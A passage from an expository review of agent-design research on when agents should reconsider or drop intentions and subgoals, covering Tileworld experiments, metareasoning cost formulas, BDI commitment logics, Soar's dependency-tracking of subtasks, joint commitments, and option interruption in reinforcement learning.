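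Ideally, the test for whether to deliberate would return "true" exactly when deliberating would change the agent's intentions. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) give this condition for optimal reconsideration in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*. The cautious agent never misses an occasion to change its intentions but deliberates needlessly the rest of the time, while the bold agent avoids that needless deliberation but misses occasions when deliberating would have changed them.

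An agent can't apply the condition directly, because it would have to know, before deliberating, what it would decide. The condition also ignores how much a change is worth, so by this standard Rosie was right to deliberate even in the story where a long comparison brought only a slight gain.

The decision-theoretic test deals with both problems. Russell and Wefald, who devised it, treat deliberating as one more action the agent can take. At any moment the agent has a default action, *a*₀, which here is the next step of its plan. Deliberation *d* may replace this with another action, *a_d*. The estimated value of deliberating is

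*V*(*d*) = *U*(*a_d*) − *U*(*a*₀) − *C*(*d*)

where *U* is the estimated utility of an action's outcome and *C*(*d*) is the cost of the time spent deliberating. The agent deliberates if *V*(*d*) is positive and otherwise takes the next step of its plan. If deliberation would only confirm the plan, the first two terms cancel and the agent loses *C*(*d*). The test from the first section, *p* × *S* > *c*, has the same form, with *p* × *S* as the expected improvement.

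For the grid, Schut and Wooldridge replace these utilities with distances. The agent reconsiders when

*distance to its intended hole* > *average distance* / *estimated new holes*

The average distance is the mean of the distances from the agent to every cell on the grid. The agent estimates how many new holes have appeared since it last deliberated from how fast the world changes. The more new holes there are, the more likely one is closer than the current target.

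Suppose the average distance stays at 10 steps, planning takes no time, and a new hole appears every three steps. An agent sets off for a hole 12 steps away. After three steps, it has nine to go and estimates one new hole. Nine is less than 10 / 1, so it continues. After four steps, it has eight to go and estimates 1.33 new holes. Eight is more than 10 / 1.33 = 7.5, so it reconsiders. If the hole had been 10 steps away at the start, the agent would never have reconsidered. The agent reconsiders only when the remaining distance times the estimated number of new holes exceeds 10. This product peaks halfway through the trip, so an agent that gets that far without reconsidering will complete its plan.

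The test is in effect a timer, set by how fast the world changes and how long the trip is. It makes some sense for the agent to become more committed as it nears its target, but the formula has no term for whether the intended hole is still there or where the new holes are.

The adaptive agent nevertheless beat both fixed agents at every level of dynamism when planning took no time. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent shrank, until the two were about equally effective when planning took four steps. Schut and Wooldridge argue that the adaptive agent was still better because it moved much less for a similar score. This is an advantage only if moving uses a resource such as battery power, which the effectiveness measure didn't account for.

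Schut and Wooldridge also recorded how much of each plan the adaptive agent carried out before replanning. This share fell as the world sped up, as one would expect. It also fell as planning took longer, which is surprising because, under the value formula, an agent should deliberate *less* when deliberation takes longer. They explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so the agent has to replan sooner. This effect is real, and the grid formula captures it through the number of new holes. But the formula leaves out *C*(*d*), so nothing offsets the effect when planning is slow. This may be partly why the adaptive agent lost its lead.

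### Reconsidering when something happens

An agent can also reconsider only when particular events occur. Parsons and colleagues tried this with Milou, a simulated food-factory robot that has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to an "electronic mouth" in the quality control lab. One program steers the robot and another decides where it should go. Every tenth of a second, the steering program reports two numbers between 0 and 1. *Satisfaction* measures how far the robot has achieved its current intention, and *adequacy* measures how well the current route suits it. The deciding program reconsiders when satisfaction rises or adequacy drops.

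In one example, Milou sets out for room A, which is slightly nearer, and after about 20 seconds finds the door closed, so adequacy drops to 0. The steering program finds another way in through a cluttered corridor, but this raises adequacy to only 0.2. About ten seconds after Milou reaches the door, the deciding program reconsiders and sends Milou to room B first. When Milou heads back to A, the door is still closed and adequacy drops again. The deciding program reconsiders, finds no alternative and keeps the intention, so Milou squeezes through the corridor.

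That second reconsideration changed nothing, so it was a mistake under Parsons and colleagues' condition. A sensible rule would probably have done the same, since the program couldn't know there was no alternative until it had looked. The robot also waits briefly before responding to a drop in adequacy, which gives the steering program time to find a way around the obstacle. An override that responded at once would reopen many decisions over problems that were about to go away.

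Event-based rules miss events their designer didn't list. Milou's deciding program can't detect an open door that offers an unexpected shortcut, because neither number changes while the current route is still fine. Parsons and colleagues ran the example only in simulation and didn't compare it with bold or cautious robots, so it shows how such a rule works but not how well it performs.

### Reasoning about reasoning, and where it stops

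Schut and Wooldridge's test is a form of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. Their paper *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* uses chess as an example. Choosing an opening move is ordinary reasoning, and deciding whether the choice is worth thinking about is metareasoning. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier distinguished "type I" rationality, which means picking the action with the highest expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which also takes into account the effort of working out which action that is.

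This could lead to a regress. If an agent should deliberate only when it is worth the time, then it should presumably also assess whether deliberation is worth the time only when that assessment is itself worth the time, and so on. Parsons and colleagues describe a "tower of meta-controllers", in which a higher level chooses the strategy that the level below uses to decide when to deliberate. They see this as an opportunity because it would let a robot correct a policy that doesn't suit its surroundings. But the tower has to end at some level for the robot to act.

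One reason to stop adding levels of checks early is that each new check can save less time than the one before. Suppose deliberating takes four minutes and checking whether to deliberate takes ten seconds. A second check, which decides whether to run the first, can save at most those ten seconds. If it took two seconds, it would have to make the first check unnecessary more than a fifth of the time to save any time overall. A third check could save at most two seconds. The higher levels that Parsons and colleagues have in mind can be worth more because they change a policy the robot uses many times, but for the same reason the robot needs to run them only occasionally.

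The designer can also do the higher-level reasoning beforehand. Schut and Wooldridge's review describes *bounded optimality*, an approach that aims to find the agents that behave as well as possible given their computational resources. A designer could use this standard to compare whole programs, including very simple ones, and install the best. The agent would then follow its rule without checking whether the rule was worth following, much as Bratman thinks people rely on habit. The regress ends with the designer, who has more time but must know in advance what kind of world the agent will face. Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent relies on similar knowledge.

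### Too costly or too narrow

Cariani argues that existing accounts of reconsideration, when detailed enough to use, either require too much computation or fit only one task. The points threshold fits only one task, while Kinny and Georgeff's timetable fits any. Cariani finds the timetable too crude, however, because it tracks only how much time has passed, and whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed.

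Cariani criticizes the adaptive agent's two estimates as arbitrary. The agent's position and the number of new holes affect whether deliberation is worthwhile, but so do the value of the holes and how close the new ones are. Oddly, an agent at the edge of the grid is more likely to stick to its plan than one in the middle, wherever the new holes are, because its average distance to the other cells is larger. Cariani adds that the features that matter might change during a run, in which case no formula this specific could be right throughout.

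He also doubts that the agent is engaged in metareasoning in any interesting sense. It compares two numbers about its surroundings, which could be described as comparing the value of acting with the value of deliberating or, equally well, as a quick test of the environment. He thinks the first description adds little or nothing to the second. In a looser sense, metareasoning includes any process that decides whether to continue reasoning, and therefore every override rule, including his own.

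I think the best reply is that the general formula and the grid formula serve different purposes. The general formula isn't tied to any particular task, and no agent has to compute it in full. The grid formula is meant only for the grid and takes just one division and one comparison. Cariani himself says that a theory could consist of a general formulation from which task-specific rules follow as special cases. The designer can also use the general formula to check a simpler rule. We used it to see that the grid rule leaves out the cost of planning, which we couldn't have said if the rule were just a test of the environment that happened to score well.

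This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The general formula specifies what to estimate but not how to do so with little computation, and two designers could derive quite different rules from it. Van Zee and Icard, for example, have written several metareasoning strategies for a single Tileworld agent. Every new task needs its own shortcut. Cariani's proposal to compare options on factors the agent already knows requires less of this work, but the designer must still choose the factors and set a threshold for each. The value formula could help set those thresholds, so the two approaches may be less opposed than he suggests.

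### From the grid to other agents

Pollack acknowledges that Tileworld gives up realism for control, at least in the short run. She expected other settings to show a similar tension between reasoning time and missed opportunities, and suggested looking at where commitment is most valuable in each. The experiments support the general conclusions that no single level of commitment is best everywhere, that caution hurts performance more when thinking is slow, and that an agent that adapts to how fast its world changes can beat one with a fixed level of commitment.

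The numbers themselves don't transfer from one environment to another. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* criticises Tileworld and a more realistic forest-fire simulator for lacking a general way to measure how complex and changeable a world is. Without one, we can't say whether Pollack's 20 and Schut and Wooldridge's 28 describe similar worlds, or what number would describe an office or a software project. Someone building an agent for either would have to measure the crossover again.

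The grid also leaves out some of the main reasons for making commitments. Nobody is relying on a Tileworld agent to fill a particular hole, so it can change its mind without letting anyone down. On the simplified grids it can also drop a hole without disturbing the rest of its plan, which the agent writing the hospital report could not do with its dataset. The experiments therefore test Bratman's argument from limited resources but barely test his argument from coordination. They probably make changing one's mind look less disruptive than it usually is.

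The agent tries to score points throughout, so a hole is always worth something while it remains on the grid. It stops being worth pursuing only when it disappears or a better one appears. None of the Tileworld experiments tests whether an agent would notice a change like the editor's cut, which left the dataset available but useless.

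## Subgoals that end when their reason ends

An agent can detect a change like the editor's cut if it stores its reason for adopting a subgoal with the subgoal. The reason for the dataset might be that the outline contains a chapter on regional waiting times. Once the chapter is gone, the agent drops the subgoal without comparing the dataset with any alternative. Logicians described agents of this kind around 1990, and researchers later built a version of the rule into Soar, an architecture for agents that run on if-then rules.

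### Commitments with an exit

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) characterises intention by when an agent may drop a goal. An agent keeps a *persistent goal* until it believes either that it has reached the goal or that it never can. An agent that may drop a goal only for these two reasons is *fanatically* committed. If the goal is a *relativised* persistent goal, the agent attaches a background condition to it and may also drop the goal once it believes that the condition no longer holds. The condition may be a fact about the world or another of the agent's goals, so the agent can hold the subgoal "get the dataset" relative to the goal "write the regional chapter".

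Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat commitment as a rule about how intentions carry over from one moment to the next. They define three types of agent, whose rules share one form:

INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U (BEL(*p*) or *exit*) ]

Here ◇*p* means that *p* becomes true at some point, "inevitable" means on every course the future could take, and U means "until". In words, an agent that intends to bring about *p* keeps that intention until it believes *p* is true or the exit condition holds. The types differ only in their exit condition.

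- A *blindly committed* agent has no exit condition, so it stops only when it believes it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent also stops when it no longer believes that *p* is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent also stops when *p* is no longer one of its goals.

Suppose the dataset application takes 30 hours of work. After 10 hours, the editor cuts the chapter and tells the agent. After 22 hours, the health authority announces that it will never release the figures. The open-minded agent stops at 10 hours, provided it gives up the goal of having the dataset along with the chapter. The single-minded agent continues, because the cut has made the figures useless but no harder to get. It stops at 22 hours. The blind agent continues even then, because it stops only when it believes it has the data. If the authority had granted access instead, the blind and single-minded agents would both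 have finished the application and received a dataset they couldn't use.

The open-minded agent's rule tests whether the dataset is still a goal, but nothing in it removes the dataset from the agent's goals when the chapter is dropped. A relativised goal supplies this link because the chapter is its stated condition. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent can give up the chapter but won't reconsider the dataset once it has chosen it as the means. Read literally, the single-minded rule would keep this agent filling in forms until hour 22.

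Rao and Georgeff add an axiom against endless postponement, under which every intention ends at some point. A blind agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so the two axioms together imply that it will eventually believe this. After a final refusal, that belief would be false. The axioms therefore can't describe a blind agent that stays correctly informed when it can't succeed. Rao and Georgeff present their types as a way of comparing agents' behaviour, and don't claim that they are enough to describe realistic agents.

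A subgoal's reason can itself depend on another reason. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), van Zee, Doder and colleagues describe a household robot, Bobby, that intends to cook dinner. This intention depends on Bobby's intention to buy ingredients, which depends on the assumption that the owner's friends are coming. Bobby can assume this as long as it doesn't believe they aren't coming, so it can plan the meal before they confirm. If Bobby learns that they have cancelled, it should drop both intentions. It may then have to drop other beliefs and plans that depended on those intentions, and any that depended on them in turn.

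### A record that grows with the work

The logical rules do not specify how a program should keep track of its reasons. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) addresses this for agents that divide a task into subtasks. In Soar, a subtask consists of a subgoal and a separate area of memory for the agent's work on it. When the subtask ends, Soar deletes that memory.

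Some items in an agent's memory follow from other items. *Truth maintenance* software stores the reasons for each such conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. But an agent also needs items that persist without this support, such as the running total it keeps while counting objects. Wray and Laird call these items *assumptions*. An agent may make an assumption because of something at a higher level of the task, then keep it after that level has changed.

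Agents in TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated combat aircraft, can continue with a tactic after the reason for it has ended. Before an attack, the lead pilot counts the planes on both sides. It chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more planes and an offensive one otherwise, provided the rules of engagement allow deadly force. If an enemy plane then flees and makes the sides equal, the count in memory doesn't change, so the pilot wrongly continues with a defensive attack. Other friendly pilots may meanwhile expect an offensive one.

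A programmer could write a rule that discards the count whenever a plane leaves. But TacAir-Soar has more than 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep, and the programmer would have to foresee every way a change at one level could undermine an assumption at another. Wray and Laird found such rules laborious to write and usually incomplete. They wanted the architecture to detect the problem in any task.

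The existing version of Soar did part of this. When a subtask began, Soar recorded the items that had led to it, and it deleted the subtask if any of those items changed. Wray and Laird call these items the subtask's *support set*. They call the method *Fixed Hierarchical Justification* because the support set never changes after the subtask begins. The set therefore leaves out anything the agent comes to rely on later.

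*Dynamic Hierarchical Justification* keeps adding to the record:

1. When the agent begins a subtask, the architecture records the conditions that led to it.
2. Whenever the agent stores a new assumption in the subtask, the architecture traces the reasons for that assumption back to items at higher levels and adds those items to the support set.
3. If any item in the support set changes, the architecture deletes the subtask, its memory and every subtask below it.
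4. The agent then chooses what to do next from the current situation. It may start the same subtask again, which Wray and Laird call *regeneration*.

In the dataset example, the agent starts the subtask because the outline contains a regional chapter. While filling in the form, it sees that the chapter covers five years and assumes that it needs five years of figures. If the editor cuts the chapter, both methods delete the subtask, because the chapter was in the support set from the start. If the editor instead extends the chapter to ten years, the fixed record doesn't change, so the agent requests only half the figures it needs. The dynamic record contains the five-year range, so the architecture deletes the subtask and the agent starts a new application for ten years.

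This method, like the staleness score for language-model agents in the first section, discards a plan without deliberation. But it responds only to changes in items the agent used, whereas a staleness score adds up many kinds of changes.

### Keeping a separate record for each assumption

A more precise method, which Wray and Laird call *Assumption Justification*, would give each assumption its own list of reasons and remove only the assumptions whose reasons had failed. The agent could then keep the sponsor's details and change only the number of years. Members of the Soar group built it and tried it in a flight simulator, Air-Soar, where the agent took at least twice as long as the original. Its memory also kept growing during manoeuvres that took minutes, because it had to keep old assumptions in case it needed to restore them.

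The method is slow because it builds a separate list for every item and merges earlier lists into later ones. For *n* items, the work can grow in proportion to 1 + 2 + … + *n*, which is up to 5,050 steps for 100 items. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification keeps a single list per subtask and inspects each item at most once, so it needs no more than about 100 steps. Wray and Laird abandoned the slower but more precise method after the flight-simulator result, although they thought further work might have improved it.

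Their choice relies on dividing tasks so that everything in a subtask depends on roughly the same facts. A change that undermines one assumption then probably undermines the others too, so deleting the whole subtask wastes little work. If a designer puts two unrelated jobs into one subtask, a change that affects only one of them also destroys the work on the other.

### Fixed and growing records compared

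Wray and Laird compared agents with fixed and dynamic records in two settings. In the first, an agent used a simulated gripper to stack three blocks in a set order, starting from each of 981 arrangements. Nothing moved unless the agent moved it, so a better record could help only a little. They included this setting to see how much overhead the method would add where it wasn't needed.

The second setting was a smaller version of TacAir-Soar, in which a lead pilot and its partner, the "wing", flew a patrol and intercepted an enemy plane. Each run lasted ten minutes of simulated time, and each type of agent flew 43 to 56 measured runs in each role. The lead spent most of its time waiting, while the wing constantly adjusted its position to stay in formation. The table shows the size of each program and its average workload.

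| Measure | Blocks, fixed | Blocks, dynamic | Lead, fixed | Lead, dynamic | Wing, fixed | Wing, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the program | 188 | 175 | 591 | 539 | 591 | 539 |
| Rules fired per run | 720 | 856 | 2,438 | 2,064 | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Processor time per run (milliseconds) | 413 | 392 | 1,683 | 1,030 | 12,576 | 2,175 |

In the block world, the dynamic agent made 141 decisions per task on average, against 87 for the fixed one, because it kept losing subtasks and choosing them again. For instance, picking up a block changed the conditions that had led it to decide to stack that block. The dynamic agent still used slightly less processor time, but Wray and Laird attribute this to the new rules, which were quicker to match against memory. They don't expect the same saving in other systems.

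The wing's processor time fell by more than four-fifths with the dynamic record, but much of the improvement came from a related change to the program. The old wing stored its steering commands inside individual subtasks, so one subtask could repeat a command that another had already issued. Under the new method, the agent had to store commands at the top level to avoid losing them, and every subtask could read them there. This stopped the repetition and cut the number of commands from 1,704 to 869 per run. A programmer could presumably have made the same change in the old agent.

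The dynamic agents also had an advantage in programming effort. Wray and Laird left the fixed agents as other programmers had written them, which kept them from weakening the benchmark, but they made 235 additions, deletions and other changes to the dynamic pilots' rules. The results show that an agent can use the new method without becoming slower overall, but not how much of the gain came from the method itself.

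A small additional test checks more directly whether the agent notices that the reason for a subgoal is gone. The agent is holding block 2 and has chosen an empty space for it when somebody puts another block there. The fixed agent fails because its programmer assumed that blocks don't move by themselves. The dynamic agent has no rules about blocks moving either, but its support set includes the facts that made the space count as empty. If the new block is unrelated to the tower, the architecture deletes the subtask of putting block 2 down, and the agent looks for another space. If it is block 3, the agent puts block 2 on top of it, which is the next step in building the tower.

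### When the recorded reasons still hold

Wray and Laird acknowledge that their method covers only part of the problem of reconsideration. It detects only changes in recorded dependencies, so an agent still needs deliberation to recognize that a subgoal has become a poor choice while its recorded reasons hold.

The editor might keep the regional chapter while a statistics office publishes equally good regional figures for free. The chapter would still need data and the health authority would still be willing to provide it, so nothing in the support set would change. The agent would continue with an application that is no longer worth the effort. It could detect this from the record only if it had relied on the absence of free figures when it chose the dataset or worked on the application.

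Cariani's override, by contrast, detects better alternatives but not lost reasons. The free figures would probably trigger it, since they take much less work to get, but the editor's cut did not. An agent could use both rules to cover both cases. It would still fail to drop a subgoal that had slowly come to require too much work if no alternative turned up and no recorded fact changed.

An agent can also keep a subgoal on grounds that nobody would accept. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby plans to buy food and later cleaning equipment, although it has money for only one of them. If Bobby could rob a bank in between, the two intentions pass the test, which checks only whether Bobby can carry out both. The logic may even imply that Bobby *will* rob the bank. The designer has to exclude the robbery by some other means.

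### Losing a subgoal over nothing

The reverse error is to delete a subgoal because of a change that doesn't matter. In the first section, the agent learned that a second chapter could also use the restricted figures. Suppose it now relies on both chapters, and the editor cuts the first. The second is reason enough to continue, but if the agent's dynamic record lists both chapters, it ends the subtask when either is cut. Wray and Laird accept this imprecision because tracking alternative sets of reasons was part of what made the more precise method slow.

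The risk of deletion grows with the number of items in the record. If each item has a 1% chance of changing in an hour, independently of the others, a subtask with ten items has about a 10% chance of being deleted in that hour, and one with 50 items has about a 39% chance. An agent that records everything it relied on may therefore be unable to finish a long subtask, even if hardly any of the changes would have altered its decision.

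Some subtasks change the conditions that justified them. When a pilot calculates a turn from its current heading and starts to turn, the heading changes, and the architecture deletes the calculation. This caused more trouble when the pilot launched a missile. In the old program, a single subtask pressed the fire button and then waited for the missile to clear the aircraft, and it could start only when no missile was in the air. Under the new method, the launch made this condition false, so the architecture deleted the subtask before the pilot had finished waiting. The pilot was then supposed to keep radar contact with the target so that the missile could reach it. Instead, it started the subtask again and fired all its missiles, without success.

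Wray and Laird fixed this by making the wait a separate subtask whose condition is that a missile has just been launched. The pilot then behaved correctly but reacted more slowly. The average time between an enemy coming into range and the launch rose from 0.27 to 0.95 seconds, partly because the pilot had to choose each step separately and partly because it kept restarting its aim as the planes moved. The delay didn't let any enemy escape that the old pilots would have hit, but it could matter in a faster engagement.

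When an action must not be interrupted, the designer can have the agent copy the relevant facts to the top level of memory at the start and work only from the copies. Later changes to the originals then don't affect the subtask. This deliberately commits the agent to the subtask, so it needs another rule to end that commitment. The designer must also identify such actions in advance.

Interrupted work may also leave something to clean up. A cook who has to take an injured child to hospital should turn off the stove first, even though dinner no longer matters. If the architecture deletes the cooking subtask and everything in it, the agent may lose the fact that the stove is on. Wray and Laird solve this by storing such facts at the top level, where they outlast the subtask and can trigger the clean-up.

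The case for automatic deletion depends on how easily the agent can start again. Wray and Laird argue that deciding whether and how to repair a plan can take as long as making a new one, so the agent may as well delete and rebuild. This is reasonable for a count of aircraft, which a pilot can repeat quickly, but much less reasonable for an application that has spent three weeks in a queue. If the agent withdrew the application just because the editor had renamed the chapter, it would have to join the queue again.

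When a subgoal that takes a lot of work loses its reason, it seems better to have the agent reconsider it and decide whether to stop. Wray and Laird suggest this possibility in a footnote. They also describe a planning method that already works this way, *rationale-based monitoring*, in which the planner monitors the facts its plan relies on and considers whether the plan needs repair when one of them changes. The record of reasons then acts as an override rule. A false alarm takes some thinking time but leaves the application in the queue.

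### When others rely on the subgoal

When the editor cuts the chapter, the agent has good reason to stop working on the dataset application. But the application's sponsor may be drafting a letter, and will keep working for nothing if the agent stops without telling them. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) extend the theory of persistent goals to such cases in *On Acting Together*. They argue that members of a team must be aware of and care about the state of the joint effort, not just act at the same time in a coordinated way.

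Stone's lecture slides set out two simple definitions of joint commitment that show the difficulty. Under the first, each member intends to do their part and all of them know this, so a member who privately discovers that the goal is pointless can just walk away. The second also requires this shared knowledge to last until everyone knows that the activity is over. This rules out the ordinary case in which one member finds out first, since that member can't sensibly keep intending to do something pointless until the others learn of it. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Hector J. Levesque et al.'s On Acting Together*, traces the problem to the symmetry of mutual belief, which leaves out a discovery that one member has made but not yet shared.

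The theory addresses this with a *weak achievement goal*. A member has such a goal if it either still wants to reach the goal, or believes that the team has reached it, can't reach it or no longer has a reason to, *and* aims to let the team know. The agent that hears of the editor's cut can stop filling in forms at once, but it gains a new subgoal, to inform the sponsor. If its message bounces, it has to try another way. An important consequence of the theory, according to Levesque and colleagues, is that it predicts what team members will often need to tell one another.

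If a system like Soar stores the fact that the sponsor is waiting only in the dataset subtask's memory, it will delete that fact along with the subtask, and the agent won't know whom to tell. The designer therefore has to keep such facts at the top level, as with the stove.

Telling people doesn't by itself make a commitment worth relying on. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, write that logical theories usually let an agent drop its part of a shared goal if it believes that its part is impossible, that the shared goal is no longer worth pursuing, or that others have dropped their parts. They object that the second condition could let an agent abandon the others because it has found something slightly better to do. Background conditions can have the same effect. An agent that promises to help "unless a better goal comes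 up" has promised almost nothing, even though the condition for dropping its commitment is clear.

One remedy is to charge the agent a penalty for withdrawing, but the person relying on it still can't tell how likely it is to withdraw anyway. Durfee and Singh propose that the agent promise a probability instead. In one of their examples, an agent can offer an operator an analysis within two minutes with at least 95% probability, or within one minute with only 50% probability. The operator can plan around the first offer, but with the second she would start the analysis herself in case the agent failed.

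The agent keeps such a promise by following a policy that is expected to deliver the result with at least the promised probability, so it can fail through bad luck without breaking the promise. In another example, a robot promises a person a 95% chance that it will open a gate, using a switch that works 70% of the time. Two attempts give a 91% chance of opening the gate and three give about 97%, so the robot must be prepared to make a third. It may plan to leave early if a crowd gathers, as long as the probability it promised already allows for this. If it decides only after two failures that it would rather be elsewhere, and leaves, it has broken the promise, even if it tells the person.

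## Interrupting a subgoal in reinforcement learning and in planning

An agent could decide whether to drop a subgoal by making a single comparison, if it knew how much reward to expect from continuing and how much from choosing again now. This comparison could replace two separate rules, one that detects when the reason for the subgoal no longer holds and one that detects better alternatives. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards, routinely estimate both amounts.

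### Options and the rule for interrupting them

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action for a subtask an *option*. An option consists of the situations in which the agent can start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives its probability of ending in each situation. For example, a robot can start its "open the door" option when it is in front of a door. It reaches for the handle, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the robot recognises that the door is open. A designer can add a time limit. Without one, the robot keeps working at the handle even if it no longer needs to go through the door.

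Interruption gives the agent another way to stop. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the total reward the agent can expect if, in situation *s*, it continues option *o* to its end and then chooses further options by its usual policy. Let *V*(*s*) be the total it can expect if it uses that policy to choose an option right away. The agent interrupts the option when

*Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*).

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and is walking to a doorway on its way to an exit. It will reach the exit in 12 steps if it continues to the doorway first, and in 9 if it chooses again now. The value of continuing, *Q*, is therefore −12 and the value of choosing again, *V*, is −9, so the robot interrupts its walk to the doorway.

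In the hospital example, the editor's cut would lower *Q*, because finishing the application would no longer improve the report. Free figures from a statistics office would raise *V*. The agent can detect both changes with the same test, as long as its value estimates are up to date.

Cariani rejected comparisons of overall desirability because they take so much work, but here the agent has already done that work while planning or learning. It computed *Q* for every option to choose among them, so while acting it only has to look up and compare the values. Sutton and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as requiring almost no extra computation.

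### Why interrupting never lowers the expected reward

Sutton and colleagues prove that if the values are correct, an agent that interrupts by this rule can expect at least as much reward as one that completes every option. The proof compares two agents that start in the same situation with the same option.

1. The first agent completes every option. The second may interrupt its current option once, and from then on behaves exactly like the first.
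2. If no situation arises in which interrupting looks better, the two agents take the same actions and can expect the same reward.
3. If one does arise, both agents have collected the same reward up to that point. From there the first can expect *Q*(*s*, *o*) and the second *V*(*s*), which is larger. Averaged over everything that might happen, the second agent does at least as well.
4. Now let the second agent also interrupt the option it chooses next. The same argument applies from the moment that option starts, so this can't lower the expected reward either. Repeating the step for the third option, the fourth and so on gives an agent that may always interrupt.

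For example, if the robot could save three steps on 30% of its trips, allowing it to interrupt once saves an average of 0.9 steps per trip. The expected reward strictly increases whenever the agent might reach a situation in which it interrupts. The agent doesn't have to take every opportunity to interrupt, so one with little computing time could run the test only occasionally and still benefit.

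Sutton and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent crossing a flat space with seven landmarks. Each landmark has an option that takes the agent straight there from within a certain distance. The best route that completes every option runs from landmark to landmark and takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as that is quicker, which cuts the corners and reduces the route to 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425, so interruption removes almost three-quarters of the extra steps.

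In a second example, the agent pushes a mass along a line from position 0 to position 2, where it must come to rest. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. An agent that completes the first option brakes almost to a standstill at the halfway point and then accelerates again, taking over 200 steps for the whole trip. The interrupting agent takes 121. Stopping at position 1 was part of the subgoal but did not help with the main goal, so the agent saved time by leaving the subgoal unfinished.

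The rule leaves very little commitment when taken to its limit. Sutton and colleagues note that an agent could interrupt at every step and switch to whichever option then has the highest value. Options would still help it plan, because an agent that plans from room to room finds good values much sooner than one that plans from cell to cell. But an agent that interrupted this freely would be as cautious as any in Tileworld. The theorem allows this because it assumes that choosing again takes no time and that nobody else relies on the agent's choice, which leaves out both of Bratman's reasons for forming intentions. It also assumes that the values are correct.

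### When the values are only estimates

A learning agent has only estimates of *Q* and *V*, and errors in them can make it abandon its best option. Suppose an agent's current option is correctly valued at 10 points. Three alternatives are each worth 9, but the agent independently estimates each at either 11 or 7, with equal probability. The chance that at least one is estimated at 11 is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8, so the agent will probably leave its best option the first time it checks. With a single alternative, the chance would be 1/2. More alternatives make the mistake more likely because the agent compares its current option with the alternative that has the highest estimate.

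If new errors arise at every step, the agent may also keep switching back and forth, for example by stepping towards one of two equally good doors and then towards the other.

Constant switching did occur in a later method, *option-critic*, in which the agent learns its options from reward, including when to end them. As it learns, the agent becomes more likely to end an option in situations where choosing again looks better, which is a gradual form of the interruption rule. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained such agents on Atari games and found that the probability of ending an option quickly rose to 100%, so that each option lasted a single step.

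Estimation error isn't the only cause. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that an agent can achieve the best policy without options, by choosing each basic action separately. Reward alone therefore gives it no reason to continue an option. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, find a further bias in the learning rule. Option-critic compares the current option with the best one available, which it can at most equal, so learning can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

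Liu and Jing also prove that the rule option-critic tends towards is useless or risky, depending on how the agent chooses options. If the agent uses the same estimates to choose an option and to decide whether to continue it, it behaves exactly like an agent that chooses again at every step. If it favours untried options when choosing but uses its raw estimates to decide whether to continue, it may stay with an option that looks good and never learn that another is better. In the worst case, its losses grow in proportion to time, while those of an agent that chooses again at every step grow only with the logarithm of time.

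They then compared agents that learned when to stop an option with agents forced to stop at every step, on a grid of four rooms. Depending on how unreliable their movements were, the agents that learned when to stop needed 12% to 24% fewer steps to reach the goal with two options, but 11% to 37% more with eight. In a variant that allowed an exact evaluation, the two kinds of agent did equally well at every number of options, and both improved about eightfold as the number rose from one to eight.

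Liu and Jing attribute the better performance of option-critic agents with more options to redundancy. Within a typical option, the agent had settled on a bad action in about 60% of situations, and a second or third option often had a better one. When they made a single-option agent explore more during training, it needed 55 steps instead of 307. These findings undermine an earlier reading that more options help because they let agents commit to longer courses of action. However, they concern agents that learn when to stop from reward alone, and don't show what happens when switching is penalized.

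### A margin for changing course

Harb and colleagues introduced such a price, the *deliberation cost*, written *η*. The agent pays it whenever it ends an option, and so learns to continue unless

*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *o*) > *η*.

They give two reasons for the margin. The first is that choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes very little, so an agent that chooses every ten steps uses roughly a tenth as much computation on choosing as one that chooses at every step. Schut and Wooldridge's metareasoning test includes a cost term for the same reason. The second is that the margin can correct for errors in the estimates. In the example with three alternatives, an alternative never looks more than 1 point better than the current option, so a margin of 1.5 would prevent every mistaken switch, but it would also make the agent ignore a real improvement of 1 point.

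In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent with a deliberation cost kept to one option along a stretch of path and ended it mostly at intersections, where it could choose a direction. At some settings, agents with the cost also scored higher than agents without it. With a cost of 0.02, the scores were 880 against 512 in Amidar, 5,400 against 1,950 in Asterix, 430 against 395 in Breakout and 20,100 against 2,625 in Hero. Those agents counted only the immediate cost of a switch. When agents also counted the switches they expected to make later, a cost of 0.01 produced lower scores than no cost in three of the four games. Harb and colleagues give one score per setting with no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

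A margin that works well in one game can be wrong for another, because its effect depends on how large the rewards are. A margin of 5 points matters a great deal when options are worth 10 points, but hardly at all when they are worth 10,000. If the margin is too high, the agent can run one option for the whole task.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) tries to avoid this tuning by letting the agent learn the margin. The target for the margin is the current option's lead over the best alternative, or zero if another option is at least as good. The penalty for leaving an option is therefore large when that option is clearly ahead and small when it has fallen behind.

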